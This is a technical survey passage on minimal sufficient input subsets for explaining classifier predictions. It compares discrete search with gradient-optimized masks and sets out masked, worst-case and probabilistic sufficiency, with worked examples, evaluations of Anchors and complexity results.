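# Minimal sufficient input subsets: discrete search compared with gradient-optimized masks

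## Explaining one prediction by a part of its input

A minimal sufficient input subset is a part of a model's input, as small as possible, that by itself leads the model to the same decision as the whole input. If a network labels a photograph "seal", the subset might be a patch with whiskers and part of a face. If a network judges from a beer review that the writer liked the aroma, the subset might be two or three words. Such a subset is a local explanation, which means it explains a single prediction and not the model's behaviour on other inputs. It also does not describe the computation inside the model.

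### Features, scores and baselines

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a class. Training fits the function to examples with known answers, and an explanation treats the trained function as fixed. The input consists of features, the units that an explanation can keep or remove, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review, or the columns of a table. We can choose how fine the features are. For example, *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, groups the points into larger pieces and treats each piece as one feature. Let $p$ be the number of features and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ the input.

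The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ for the class of interest, often an estimated probability, and decides "yes" when $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, set the threshold at 0.7 for a network that recognises handwritten digits and at 0.85 for one that rates the aroma of beers from reviews. A higher threshold usually takes more of the input to reach, so the choice of $\tau$ affects the explanation as well as the decision.

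Measuring how much a part of the input contributes on its own requires removing the rest, but most models can't accept an input with missing features. A network built for 784-pixel images, for example, needs all 784 values. The usual solution is masking, which replaces the values of the removed features with stand-in values called the baseline, written $z$. For a subset $S$ of the features, the masked input $x_S$ agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$ and with $z$ on all others.

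No baseline is quite neutral. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that may mistake a green patch painted over part of an image for grass, which may raise the score for "giraffe". Common choices are zero, the average value of each feature in the data, and, for images, a blurred copy. Carter and colleagues use the average because masking with zeros changed the predictions more in their tests, which suggests that the zeros carried information of their own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) asks that every study report the reference values it used. If the baseline alone already reaches the threshold, the empty subset is sufficient, and the method of Carter and colleagues returns no subset.

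Many explanation methods work by masking parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 methods that simulate the removal of features. Most of them produce an attribution, which gives each feature a number measuring its influence. Ranking features by these numbers doesn't show how many of the top features are needed to produce the decision together. A sufficient subset identifies a group of features that is enough, but it gives little information about their relative influence.

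### The discrete problem

In words, the task is to find, among all subsets of the features, the smallest one for which the score of the masked input still reaches the threshold. In symbols:

$$\min_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, p\}} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. Covert and colleagues list two close relatives. One fixes the size of the subset in advance and looks for the highest score, and the other maximizes the score minus a penalty $\lambda |S|$ for size. Neither relative guarantees that the result reaches a given threshold, so a user who cares about the decision itself has to check the threshold separately.

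*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a toy classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and good grades (G). It admits an applicant when the estimated probability is at least 0.50. An applicant with "yes" on all four features scores 0.9971. With "no" as the baseline for every feature, there are 16 subsets to try.

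| Features kept | Subsets that reach 0.50 | Subsets that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | empty subset 0.0002 |
| 1 | none | G 0.0426, W 0.0354, F 0.0016, E 0.0006 |
| 2 | WG 0.9057 | FG 0.2933, WF 0.2552, EG 0.1438, WE 0.1218, FE 0.0060 |
| 3 | WFG 0.9890, WEG 0.9732, FEG 0.6105, WFE 0.5642 | none |
| 4 | WFEG 0.9971 | none |

The smallest sufficient subset is work experience and good grades. The applicant would have been admitted even without passing the exam or being a first-time applicant. If the university had set its threshold at 0.95, the smallest sufficient subsets would have three features.

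Trying every subset works here because four features have only $2^4 = 16$ subsets. Each further feature doubles the count, so twenty features have about a million subsets, which a computer can still check. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so $p = 784$ and the number of subsets is $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. Going through the subsets in order of size and stopping at the first success would still take too long. There are roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose just ten pixels out of 784, and a machine that evaluated a million masked images per second would need about 700 million years to check them all.

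Some classifiers, such as the naive Bayes classifier in the admissions example, allow a shortcut. Each feature shifts the log-odds of admission by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are, so it is enough to sort the features by the size of their shift and keep them from the top until the score reaches the threshold. In a neural network, a pixel's contribution depends on which other pixels are present, so this kind of sorting can fail. Carter and colleagues remark that convexity and submodularity (a form of diminishing returns), the assumptions that usually make such searches tractable, do not fit functions learned from data.

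Exact methods that avoid listing every subset also struggle, even on small networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used general-purpose solvers on MNIST networks that were tiny even for 2018, with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and only two digits to tell apart. No solver found a smallest explanation within an hour. The result does not carry over directly to masked sufficiency, because their notion of sufficiency is stricter and so each check takes more computation.

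### Search or relax

One response is to keep the choice discrete, with every feature either in or out, and to examine only a small part of the possible subsets. An early version appears in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). The procedure cuts an image into segments and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the score least, until the network misclassifies the image. Carter and colleagues apply a similar backward selection to single features. *DD-CAM* (2026) adapts its search from delta debugging, a technique for shrinking an input that crashes a program, and applies it to units inside a vision model instead of input pixels. If the user wants a proof and not just a test on one masked input, a verifier can decide whether each deletion is safe; *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes this remove-and-verify loop as the typical approach for neural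 networks. Because a discrete search handles actual subsets throughout, it can check the one it returns, but that subset may be larger than necessary. In the admissions example, a search that happens to drop work experience first still has a sufficient subset, at 0.6105, but it cannot drop any of the other three features, so it ends with three although two would have been enough.

The other approach gives each feature a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and feeds the classifier the blend $m_i x_i + (1 - m_i) z_i$. A weight of 1 keeps the feature, a weight of 0 replaces it with the baseline, and a weight in between mixes the two. If the model is differentiable, the score changes smoothly with the weights, and its gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect it, for all features at once. An optimizer can follow this gradient while a penalty on the total weight pushes the mask towards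 zero. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used 300 such steps per image, a number that does not grow with the number of possible subsets. The result is a vector of weights, so someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a subset. More recently, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimizes soft masks that preserve a chosen output of an image model. It reports that the repeated optimization takes considerably more computation than attributions computed directly from gradients, and that the masks depend on the image composition used to fill the removed regions.

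### Keeping a decision and losing it

A sufficient subset is enough to keep the decision when everything else is masked. It can be quite different from the smallest set of features whose masking brings the score below the threshold, so that the decision is lost.

In the admissions example, masking work experience and first-time status lowers the score from 0.9971 to 0.1438, so the applicant loses the place. Yet these two features alone score only 0.2552, far too little to win it. Dabkowski and Gal also find a difference between the "smallest sufficient region" and the "smallest destroying region" of an image, using a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is very small and contains a single seal. The classifier is over 90% confident on it, although a person would have trouble recognising the animal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals.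 When an input repeats the same evidence several times, a small part of that evidence is enough to keep the decision, so changing the decision requires removing a great deal of it.

### Origins

Work on discrete search and work on gradient-optimized masks began separately. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* used a discrete search in 2014, removing image segments one at a time. Fong and Vedaldi posted their paper on gradient masks in April 2017. It posed both questions for image masks, as a "preservation game" and a "deletion game", though most of its experiments concern deletion. In May 2017, Dabkowski and Gal presented an objective that covers both questions. They trained a second network to produce the mask in a single pass, because optimizing a new mask for each image was too slow for their purposes.

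The logic-based work began with a different kind of model, the Bayesian network classifier, which computes the probability of a class from a graph of probabilistic dependencies. In May 2018 Shih and colleagues posted a paper that defined a prime-implicant explanation of such a classifier's decision as a smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The name comes from logic, where a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees a conclusion and contains no unnecessary condition. The algorithm in their paper first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, then efficiently reads explanations from it. The compilation is the bottleneck. For a naive Bayes classifier with $n$ yes/no features, the known bound on the diagram's size is on the order of $2^{n/2}$.

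Most later work on the discrete approach builds on two papers from late 2018. Carter and colleagues posted their paper on sufficient input subsets in October and published it at the AISTATS conference in 2019. They distinguished their method from Fong and Vedaldi's, arguing that a set of features whose omission changes the decision still depends on the rest of the input, whereas a sufficient subset is enough by itself to support the decision. This objection applies to the deletion game but not to the preservation game. Ignatiev and colleagues posted their paper on abductive explanations in November 2018 and published it in 2019. Their method keeps the logical guarantee of the prime implicant without the compilation step. It encodes the model as a set of constraints and sends queries to a solver one at a time, so it can be applied to neural networks and, in principle, to any model that can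 be written as constraints. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups these discrete methods into one family of sufficiency-based explanations and connects them with the search for small circuits inside a network, where the units to keep or remove are the network's own components.

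## What "sufficient" means: one replacement, every replacement or most replacements

In the admissions example, work experience and good grades were enough for admission when the other two features were set to "no". A "yes" always raises that classifier's score, so "no" is the worst value for those other features, and work experience and good grades guarantee admission whatever values they take. In many other models, a replacement value that leaves the decision unchanged in one combination can change it in another, so it matters which replacements must leave the decision unchanged for a subset to count as sufficient.

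Researchers use three standards for sufficiency. Masked sufficiency, the one used so far, requires the decision to stay the same when the other features are replaced with a single baseline. Worst-case sufficiency requires this for every replacement within a stated domain. Probabilistic sufficiency requires it only in a large enough share of cases when the other features take random values.

### Three definitions and one example

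Masked sufficiency is the condition from the discrete problem, $f(x_S) \ge \tau$. Worst-case sufficiency needs a domain $D$, the set of inputs that we are willing to consider. A subset $S$ has it if

$$f(y) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } y \in D \text{ with } y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

For probabilistic sufficiency we choose a distribution $P$ over inputs and a required probability $\rho$, such as 0.95. The condition is

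$$\Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\, f(y) \ge \tau \;\middle|\; y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \,\right] \ge \rho.$$

The vertical bar means that only inputs sharing the kept features count.

A small example shows how much the three definitions can differ. Suppose a model has three binary features, a, b and c. All three are 1 in the input, the baseline is 0 and the threshold is 0.7. The second column of the table gives the score when every feature outside the subset is 0. The third gives the lowest score over all values of those features, and the fourth counts how many combinations of their values reach the threshold.

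| Features kept | Score with the rest at 0 | Lowest score over all replacements | Replacements that reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 of 8 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 of 4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| a, b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 of 2 |
| a, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 2 |
| b, c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 of 2 |
| a, b, c | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 of 1 |

The smallest subset with masked sufficiency is {a}, which scores 0.9. It lacks worst-case sufficiency because an input with a and b but without c scores only 0.4. Every pair also fails, so only the full input has worst-case sufficiency. If b and c are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, {a} keeps the decision in two of the four cases, which is enough for $\rho = 0.5$ but not for $\rho = 0.95$.

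Worst-case sufficiency is the strongest of the three conditions. If the domain contains the masked input and everything that $P$ can produce, a subset with worst-case sufficiency also meets the other two, with probability 1. The example shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

### The case for a single baseline

Checking whether a subset has masked sufficiency takes one run of the model, works for any kind of model, and gives the same answer every time. Carter and colleagues considered replacing each missing value with a random draw from that feature's distribution in the data instead of its average, which would have brought their definition closer to the probabilistic one. For a linear model, both replacements change the prediction by the same expected amount, and they had roughly equal effects on the neural networks tested. Carter and colleagues preferred the average because sampling takes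 more computation and can give a different explanation on each run. In their view, the masked input represents the absence of information about the other features.

The main objection is that the claim depends on one artificial input. In the example, {a} reaches 0.9 only because b and c are both 0. Someone who learns that "a is sufficient" may well expect an input with both a and b to get the same decision, but it doesn't. An image that is average everywhere except in a few pixels may also resemble nothing in the training data, in which case the model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary images.

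*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) compared its verified explanations of neural networks with those of heuristic methods, and found that the heuristic subsets were not sufficient by a worst-case standard in most cases. It also describes the method of Carter and colleagues as relying on sampling, although that method usually uses a fixed baseline. Carter and colleagues' subsets do reach the threshold on the masked input, which is all they claim. The comparison is still a useful warning to anyone who reads "sufficient" in the worst-case sense.

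### The case for every replacement

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) illustrates worst-case sufficiency with a network that approves a loan. The applicant is 30 years old and has an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the explanation consists of the job and the loan history, the network approves every applicant who has both, whatever their income and age. Each feature has a stated range, such as 0 to 255 for pixel brightness, and the guarantee covers every combination of values within those ranges.

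A claim of worst-case sufficiency needs no baseline and no distribution, and a single counterexample refutes it. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example with a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. A plausible explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. But the same is true of the toad in the dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian. An explanation with worst-case sufficiency needs six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

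The model scores each class using one yes/no feature and picks the class with the highest score. For reptiles, the feature is whether the animal is venomous, and the score is 0.0290 for "yes" and −0.0445 for "no". Each of the six features in the explanation lowers the score of one other class to −0.0537 or less. Reptile then has the highest score even if the animal is not venomous, so the explanation can leave out the only feature that counts in favour of "reptile".

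The example also shows the main weakness of the worst-case standard, which is that it can require a feature only to rule out inputs that don't exist. The number of legs is in the explanation because an animal with six legs would score 0.1842 as a bug, more than the reptile class can reach. However, the explanation already includes a backbone, and no animal with a backbone has six legs.

A subset tends to need more features when it has to withstand impossible or very rare inputs. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) measured this effect on the adult census dataset, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They reduced the data to 11 features so that they could search by brute force. On the examples they tested, the smallest subsets with worst-case sufficiency contained 39% of the features on average, or about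 four. Subsets of two features, 18% of the total, kept the decision with an average probability of 0.95. Wang and colleagues expect the gap to widen with more features or more complex models, but they did not test this because brute-force search was feasible only on a small table.

### Narrowing the domain

Two common methods make the worst-case standard less demanding by shrinking the domain $D$. One is to exclude impossible inputs with constraints. In the animal example, adding the rule that nothing with a backbone has six legs removes the number of legs from the explanation, and the other five features are enough. In the example with a, b and c, suppose that b and c record the same fact in two ways and are therefore always equal. The inputs that scored 0.4 and 0.5 can no longer occur. The remaining scores for {a} are 0.9 and 0.95, so {a} is sufficient in the worst case over the constrained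 domain.

Some constraints come from the way people encode data. A column for marital status often becomes several yes/no features, one for each possible status. Ignatiev and colleagues require exactly one feature in such a group to be true, so a search for counterexamples can't return a person who is both married and divorced. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues write the set of valid inputs as a logical formula in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. The formula can also express a user's preferences about which inputs matter. They note that such a formula might not exist for some data, such as images. Stating which arrays of pixels are photographs is much harder than stating that a person has one marital status.

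Adding a constraint never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, because it only removes inputs on which the prediction would have had to stay the same. However, the guarantee then depends on the constraint being true. A constrained explanation can also reflect regularities in the data as well as the model's behaviour. For example, if a model uses only b, but b and c are always equal in the domain, then keeping c also fixes b, so {c} is sufficient even though the model never uses c.

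The other way is to keep the free features close to their original values. The domain then consists of all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, most simply

$$D = \{\, y : |y_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i \,\}.$$

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such domains to explain neural networks for images and calls the results distance-restricted explanations. Bassan and colleagues describe the restricted version as more feasible than letting the features take any value. It also suits existing tools, since network verifiers most often check whether a small perturbation of the input can change the class.

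Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the radius is 0.05. Every pixel outside the subset may then become lighter or darker by up to 0.05, about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These pixels may all change at once and in different directions, so the domain covers faint noise and slight changes in lighting. It doesn't cover a black pixel turning white, an object disappearing, or a different background. It usually leaves out the baseline too, so a subset can be sufficient within this radius and still fall short of the threshold when we replace every other pixel with its baseline value.

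A distance-restricted explanation therefore shows only which pixels must stay fixed so that slightly disturbing the others can't change the decision. If no disturbance within the radius changes the decision, no pixel has to stay fixed, and the empty subset is sufficient. The empty subset is also sufficient in the example with a, b and c, because a feature that can only be 0 or 1 can't change by as little as 0.05. As the radius increases, the smallest sufficient subset can grow but never shrink, so a subset's size means little unless the radius is also given.

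### Most replacements: Anchors

Probabilistic sufficiency considers many replacements instead of one, but requires the prediction to hold only for most of them, so a few strange inputs can't force extra features into the explanation. The best-known method of this kind is *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which explains a prediction with a rule, such as "this applicant has a job and a good loan history". The precision of a rule is the probability that the model gives the same class to a random input that satisfies the rule. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a general measure of local sufficiency and shows that, for Anchors, it equals this precision.

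For most models and distributions the precision can't be computed exactly, so Anchors estimates it. To test {a} in the example, it would hold a at 1, draw many values for b and c, run the model on each result and count how often the class stays the same. With a limited number of draws, a rule with a true precision of 0.90 could keep the class in 95 draws out of 100 by luck. *MAnchors* (2025) summarises how Anchors allows for this error: the precision must reach its threshold with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, and among the rules that meet this condition Anchors looks for the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest share of inputs.

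An early version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), searched for the shortest rule with high precision. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation for text also minimizes length, since shorter rules tend to have greater coverage. Both versions search for something close to a minimal sufficient subset, but they test sufficiency by sampling instead of using a fixed baseline or a proof.

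Precision depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from, which is the weak point of this definition. In the example, {a} preserves the decision only when b and c are equal. Its precision is therefore 0.9 if they are equal in 90% of the inputs drawn, but 0.1 if they are equal in only 10%, even though the model is the same. For text, Anchors by default replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. The precision then describes how the model treats texts with gaps in them, so it is closer to masked sufficiency than the word "probability" might suggest.

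### How well the claimed precision holds up

In 2019 Narodytska and colleagues checked the precision that Anchors reports, using a method that does not rely on its samples. They trained small binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because such networks translate exactly into logical formulas. They combined the network, the rule and the set of valid inputs into one formula, whose solutions are the valid inputs to which the rule applies. The precision is the share of these solutions for which the network gives the original class, so it can be computed by counting solutions. Exact counting was infeasible even for these networks, which had about 25 neurons per layer, so they used an approximate counter.

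The test covered three datasets that Ribeiro and colleagues also used: adult, lending (loans from the website Lending Club) and recidivism (former prisoners in North Carolina). For each dataset, Narodytska and colleagues generated rules with a required precision of 0.95 for 300 random test inputs. Anchors estimated an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The counts differed from these estimates by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult. If nearly all of the difference is overestimation, as Narodytska and colleagues conclude, the true average precision on adult was around 0.65.

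They expected Anchors to do better close to the original input, so they repeated the count with inputs that differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. The average discrepancy fell to 0.08 for lending, 0.21 for recidivism and 0.20 for adult. These gaps are still large, and they don't come from sampling error alone. The count gives every valid input the same weight, whereas Anchors samples from its own distribution. A rule can therefore have a correctly calculated precision of 0.99 under one distribution and 0.65 under the other, and a user who sees only the 0.99 can't know this.

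In the same year, Ignatiev and colleagues applied a stricter test to models that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They checked whether any possible input satisfied the rule but received a different class. Anchors had produced the four-feature rule for the pit viper. On larger datasets they also corrected the rules, adding features where a counterexample existed and removing superfluous ones where none did. The last column of the table gives the average rule size after these corrections.

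| Dataset | Features | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Average size, Anchors | Average size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| adult | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| compas (risk of reoffending) | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| german (credit risk) | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A rule with a precision of 0.99 can easily have a counterexample, so these percentages don't contradict what Anchors claims. They do show that a rule that holds most of the time rarely holds always. Explanations that always hold are also longer. On the german data, the average grew from about two features to nine.

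Later checks gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested Anchors under a distribution learned from the data, which is fairer than weighting all inputs equally. On images of the digits 3 and 5, with a required precision of 0.95, the rules preserved the decision with an estimated probability of only 0.66. On the adult dataset the figure was 0.98, with about two features per rule. This is far better than Narodytska and colleagues' result on the same dataset, but the two studies used different classifiers as well as different distributions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compared Anchors with methods designed for decision trees and found that it failed to produce explanations that were both precise and short, whether the inputs followed the data or a uniform distribution. Its rules often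 included features that weren't on the path from the root of the tree to the prediction.

### Averaging the score

Wang and colleagues also propose an alternative to Anchors that models the distribution of the data explicitly and draws the missing features from it, given the values of the kept ones. This avoids many of the unrealistic combinations that arise when a method changes features independently. The probability of keeping the decision under such a distribution is called the same-decision probability. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models, the simple kind in the admissions example.

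They therefore optimize a different quantity, the expected prediction, which is the average score over all replacements, weighted by their probability:

$$E(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\, f(y) \;\middle|\; y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \,\right].$$

The expected prediction can be computed exactly and efficiently for some pairs of classifier and distribution, such as decision trees with probabilistic circuits, a family of models designed to make such averages easy to compute. It also reflects how confident the classifier is, whereas the same-decision probability treats a score just above the threshold the same as a score of 0.99.

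The two quantities can rank subsets differently. If the values in the example are independent and equally likely, {a} has an expected prediction of 0.6875, the average of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.95. The pair {b, c} has an expected prediction of 0.775, the average of 0.6 and 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.7, even though half of the replacements change the decision, because the 0.95 offsets the 0.6.

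Wang and colleagues prove a bound that limits this problem. Let $q$ be the same-decision probability and $U$ the highest score that any replacement can reach. Scores below the threshold contribute less than $\tau$ to the average, and the rest contribute at most $U$, so $E(S) \le \tau(1 - q) + Uq$. Rearranging gives

$$q \ge \frac{E(S) - \tau}{U - \tau}.$$

For {b, c} the bound is $(0.775 - 0.7)/(0.95 - 0.7) = 0.3$, which is correct but well below the true value of 0.5. For {a} the bound is negative, so it is useless. A high expected prediction therefore gives some assurance that the decision survives, and gives more as it approaches the maximum.

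The search starts from the empty subset and adds one feature at a time, keeping a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. It stops at a size $k$ that the user chooses and returns the subset with the highest expected prediction, breaking ties in favor of the more probable combination of values. Because the size is fixed in advance, the subset may not reach a required probability. On the digits, subsets with as many pixels as the Anchors rules kept the decision with an estimated probability of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for Anchors. Ten pixels were enough to reach 0.99. With 30 pixels, the search took 347 seconds per image on 16 processor threads, while Anchors took 454 seconds on average.

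These probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the data used to compute them. Wang and colleagues drew their test samples from the same learned distribution that guided their search, which gives their method an advantage over Anchors. Such a distribution is also much easier to learn for black-and-white digits or a short table than for colour photographs. Dependence between features matters here, as it did for constraints, because a kept feature can score well by predicting the values of other features that the classifier actually uses.

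## What "minimal" means and how hard it is to reach

The whole input is always a sufficient subset of itself, so a sufficient subset explains something only if it is small. Researchers use three definitions of minimality. A sufficient subset is one-step minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, so removing several features at once also makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient subset of the input has fewer features. A minimum subset is subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal one is one-step minimal.

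Neither statement holds in reverse. In the admissions example, a search that drops work experience first can't remove any of the other three features. This set is subset-minimal but not minimum, because a different set of two features is enough. In the example with a, b and c, the full set {a, b, c} is one-step minimal under masked sufficiency, since every pair scores below 0.7. It is not subset-minimal, because {a} alone scores 0.9.

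The grades also take very different amounts of work to confirm. For a sufficient subset of 20 features, we need 20 tests to check whether it is one-step minimal. Testing all of its proper subsets takes 1,048,575 tests. To confirm that it is minimum, we also have to rule out smaller subsets that may share no features with it.

### One pass is enough for worst-case sufficiency

A notion of sufficiency is monotone if adding features to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Worst-case sufficiency is monotone, and the proof is short. Write $D_S$ for the inputs in the domain that agree with $x$ on $S$:

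$$D_S = \{\, y \in D : y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \,\}.$$

The subset $S$ is sufficient if the score reaches the threshold on every input in $D_S$. Let $T$ be a larger subset that contains $S$. An input that agrees with $x$ on all of $T$ also agrees with it on $S$, so $D_T \subseteq D_S$. If $S$ is sufficient, the score therefore reaches the threshold everywhere in $D_T$, and $T$ is sufficient too. The proof works for any domain, including one with constraints or a limited radius.

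So one-step minimal and subset-minimal mean the same thing under the worst-case standard. Suppose $S$ is one-step minimal but has a sufficient proper subset $R$. Pick a feature $i$ in $S$ but not in $R$. Then $R$ is contained in $S \setminus \{i\}$, so by monotonicity $S \setminus \{i\}$ is sufficient. This contradicts the assumption that we can't remove any single feature from $S$.

Monotonicity also means that a search never has to try removing the same feature twice. If removing $i$ from the current subset breaks sufficiency, removing it later from an even smaller subset also breaks it. A search can therefore start from the whole input, try removing each feature once, and end with a subset-minimal set. Ignatiev and colleagues use this procedure with one solver call per feature, so an MNIST image takes 784 calls. Each call can be slow, but the number of calls grows linearly with the number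 of features.

### Masked and probabilistic sufficiency are not monotone

Under masked sufficiency, adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient, as adding b to {a} does in the a-b-c example. A search that starts from {a, b, c} and removes one feature at a time stops immediately because removing any one feature leaves an insufficient subset, even though {a} alone is sufficient.

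A single pass doesn't even guarantee one-step minimality. Suppose we change the table so that {a, c} and {c} each score 0.8 and {a} scores 0.3. A pass in alphabetical order keeps a, because {b, c} scores 0.6. It then removes b, keeps c and ends with {a, c}. The search could now remove a, since {c} is enough, but the pass has already tested a. To reach a one-step minimal set, the search has to repeat its passes until one of them removes nothing. With 784 features this takes at most 307,720 runs of the model, which is often practical because each run takes little compute.

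Masked sufficiency is monotone for some models, such as the admissions classifier, whose score only rises when a "no" becomes a "yes". Neural networks rarely have this guarantee.

Probabilistic sufficiency fails in a similar way. Let the decision be "yes" if b is 0 or c is 1, and let the input have b = c = 1. If we fix nothing and draw both features uniformly from 0 and 1, the probability of "yes" is 3/4, because three of the four combinations give it. If we fix b at 1, the decision depends only on c and the probability falls to 1/2. If the required probability is 0.7, the empty subset is therefore sufficient but {b} is not.

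A search that removes one feature at a time can get stuck here too. Let b and c each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the decision be "yes" if both are 1 or neither is. For the input b = c = 1, fixing both features gives "yes" with certainty, fixing only one gives it with probability 1/3, and fixing neither gives it with probability 5/9. If the required probability is 0.5, the search keeps both features, although fixing neither would be sufficient.

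### How the difficulty depends on the model

Finding a minimum subset is harder than finding a subset-minimal one, even under the worst-case standard. Complexity theory makes this precise by measuring how the work grows with the size of the problem. Problems are usually posed as yes/no questions, in this case whether a sufficient subset with at most $k$ features exists. The smallest $k$ for which the answer is yes is the size of the minimum subset.

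A problem is in P, or solvable in polynomial time, if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. It is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. Whether a network keeps its decision on every replacement is a coNP question, since a single replacement that changes the decision proves the answer is "no". The hardest problems in a class are called complete for it, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the complete problems of NP or coNP.

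The minimum-subset question asks whether some subset of at most $k$ features keeps the decision unchanged under every replacement of the others. Answering it combines a search over subsets with a search over replacements. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even a program that could solve any NP problem instantly would still have to search for the right subset.

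Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard these questions are for three kinds of model with yes/no features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. The last column of the table covers counting the replacements that give "yes", which is necessary for computing an exact probability when all replacements are equally likely.

| Model | Check one subset | Find a minimum subset | Count the replacements |
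|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | #P-complete |

The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, and researchers widely believe that it is harder than $\Sigma_2^p$.

A perceptron gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and compares the sum with a threshold. The shortcut from the admissions example works here too, with the features ranked by how far flipping each one would move the sum toward the opposite decision.

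Checking a subset is easy for a decision tree because we can follow every branch that agrees with the kept features and see whether any of them ends in a different class. Finding the smallest subset that passes this check is hard. Every path to a different class must contain a test on a kept feature that the input answers differently, so we have to block all of these paths with as few features as possible. Smallest-cover problems like this are typically NP-complete, and Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by a reduction from one of them, finding a smallest dominating set in a graph. A subset-minimal set is still easy to find in a tree, since it takes only one quick check per feature.

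A ReLU network, a common kind in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative, is harder because it can reproduce any logical circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0, 1 - x)$ acts as NOT, and one that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ acts as AND. Any question that is hard to answer about circuits is therefore also hard to answer about these networks. Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

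Finding a subset-minimal set takes one solver call per feature, whereas finding a minimum set can take exponentially many in the worst case. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, a polynomial number of calls would not be enough to find a minimum set, even if each call were instantaneous.

Under masked sufficiency, checking whether a given subset is sufficient is trivial, but searching for a smaller sufficient subset is hard. Suppose that every feature of the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so that each subset corresponds to a string of zeros and ones. Asking whether any smaller subset is sufficient then amounts to asking whether any other string makes the network answer "yes". For a network that imitates a logical formula, this is essentially the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Because masked sufficiency is not monotone, even confirming that a set is subset-minimal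 is hard, whereas under the worst-case standard it takes only one solver call per feature.

### The probabilistic version and its approximations

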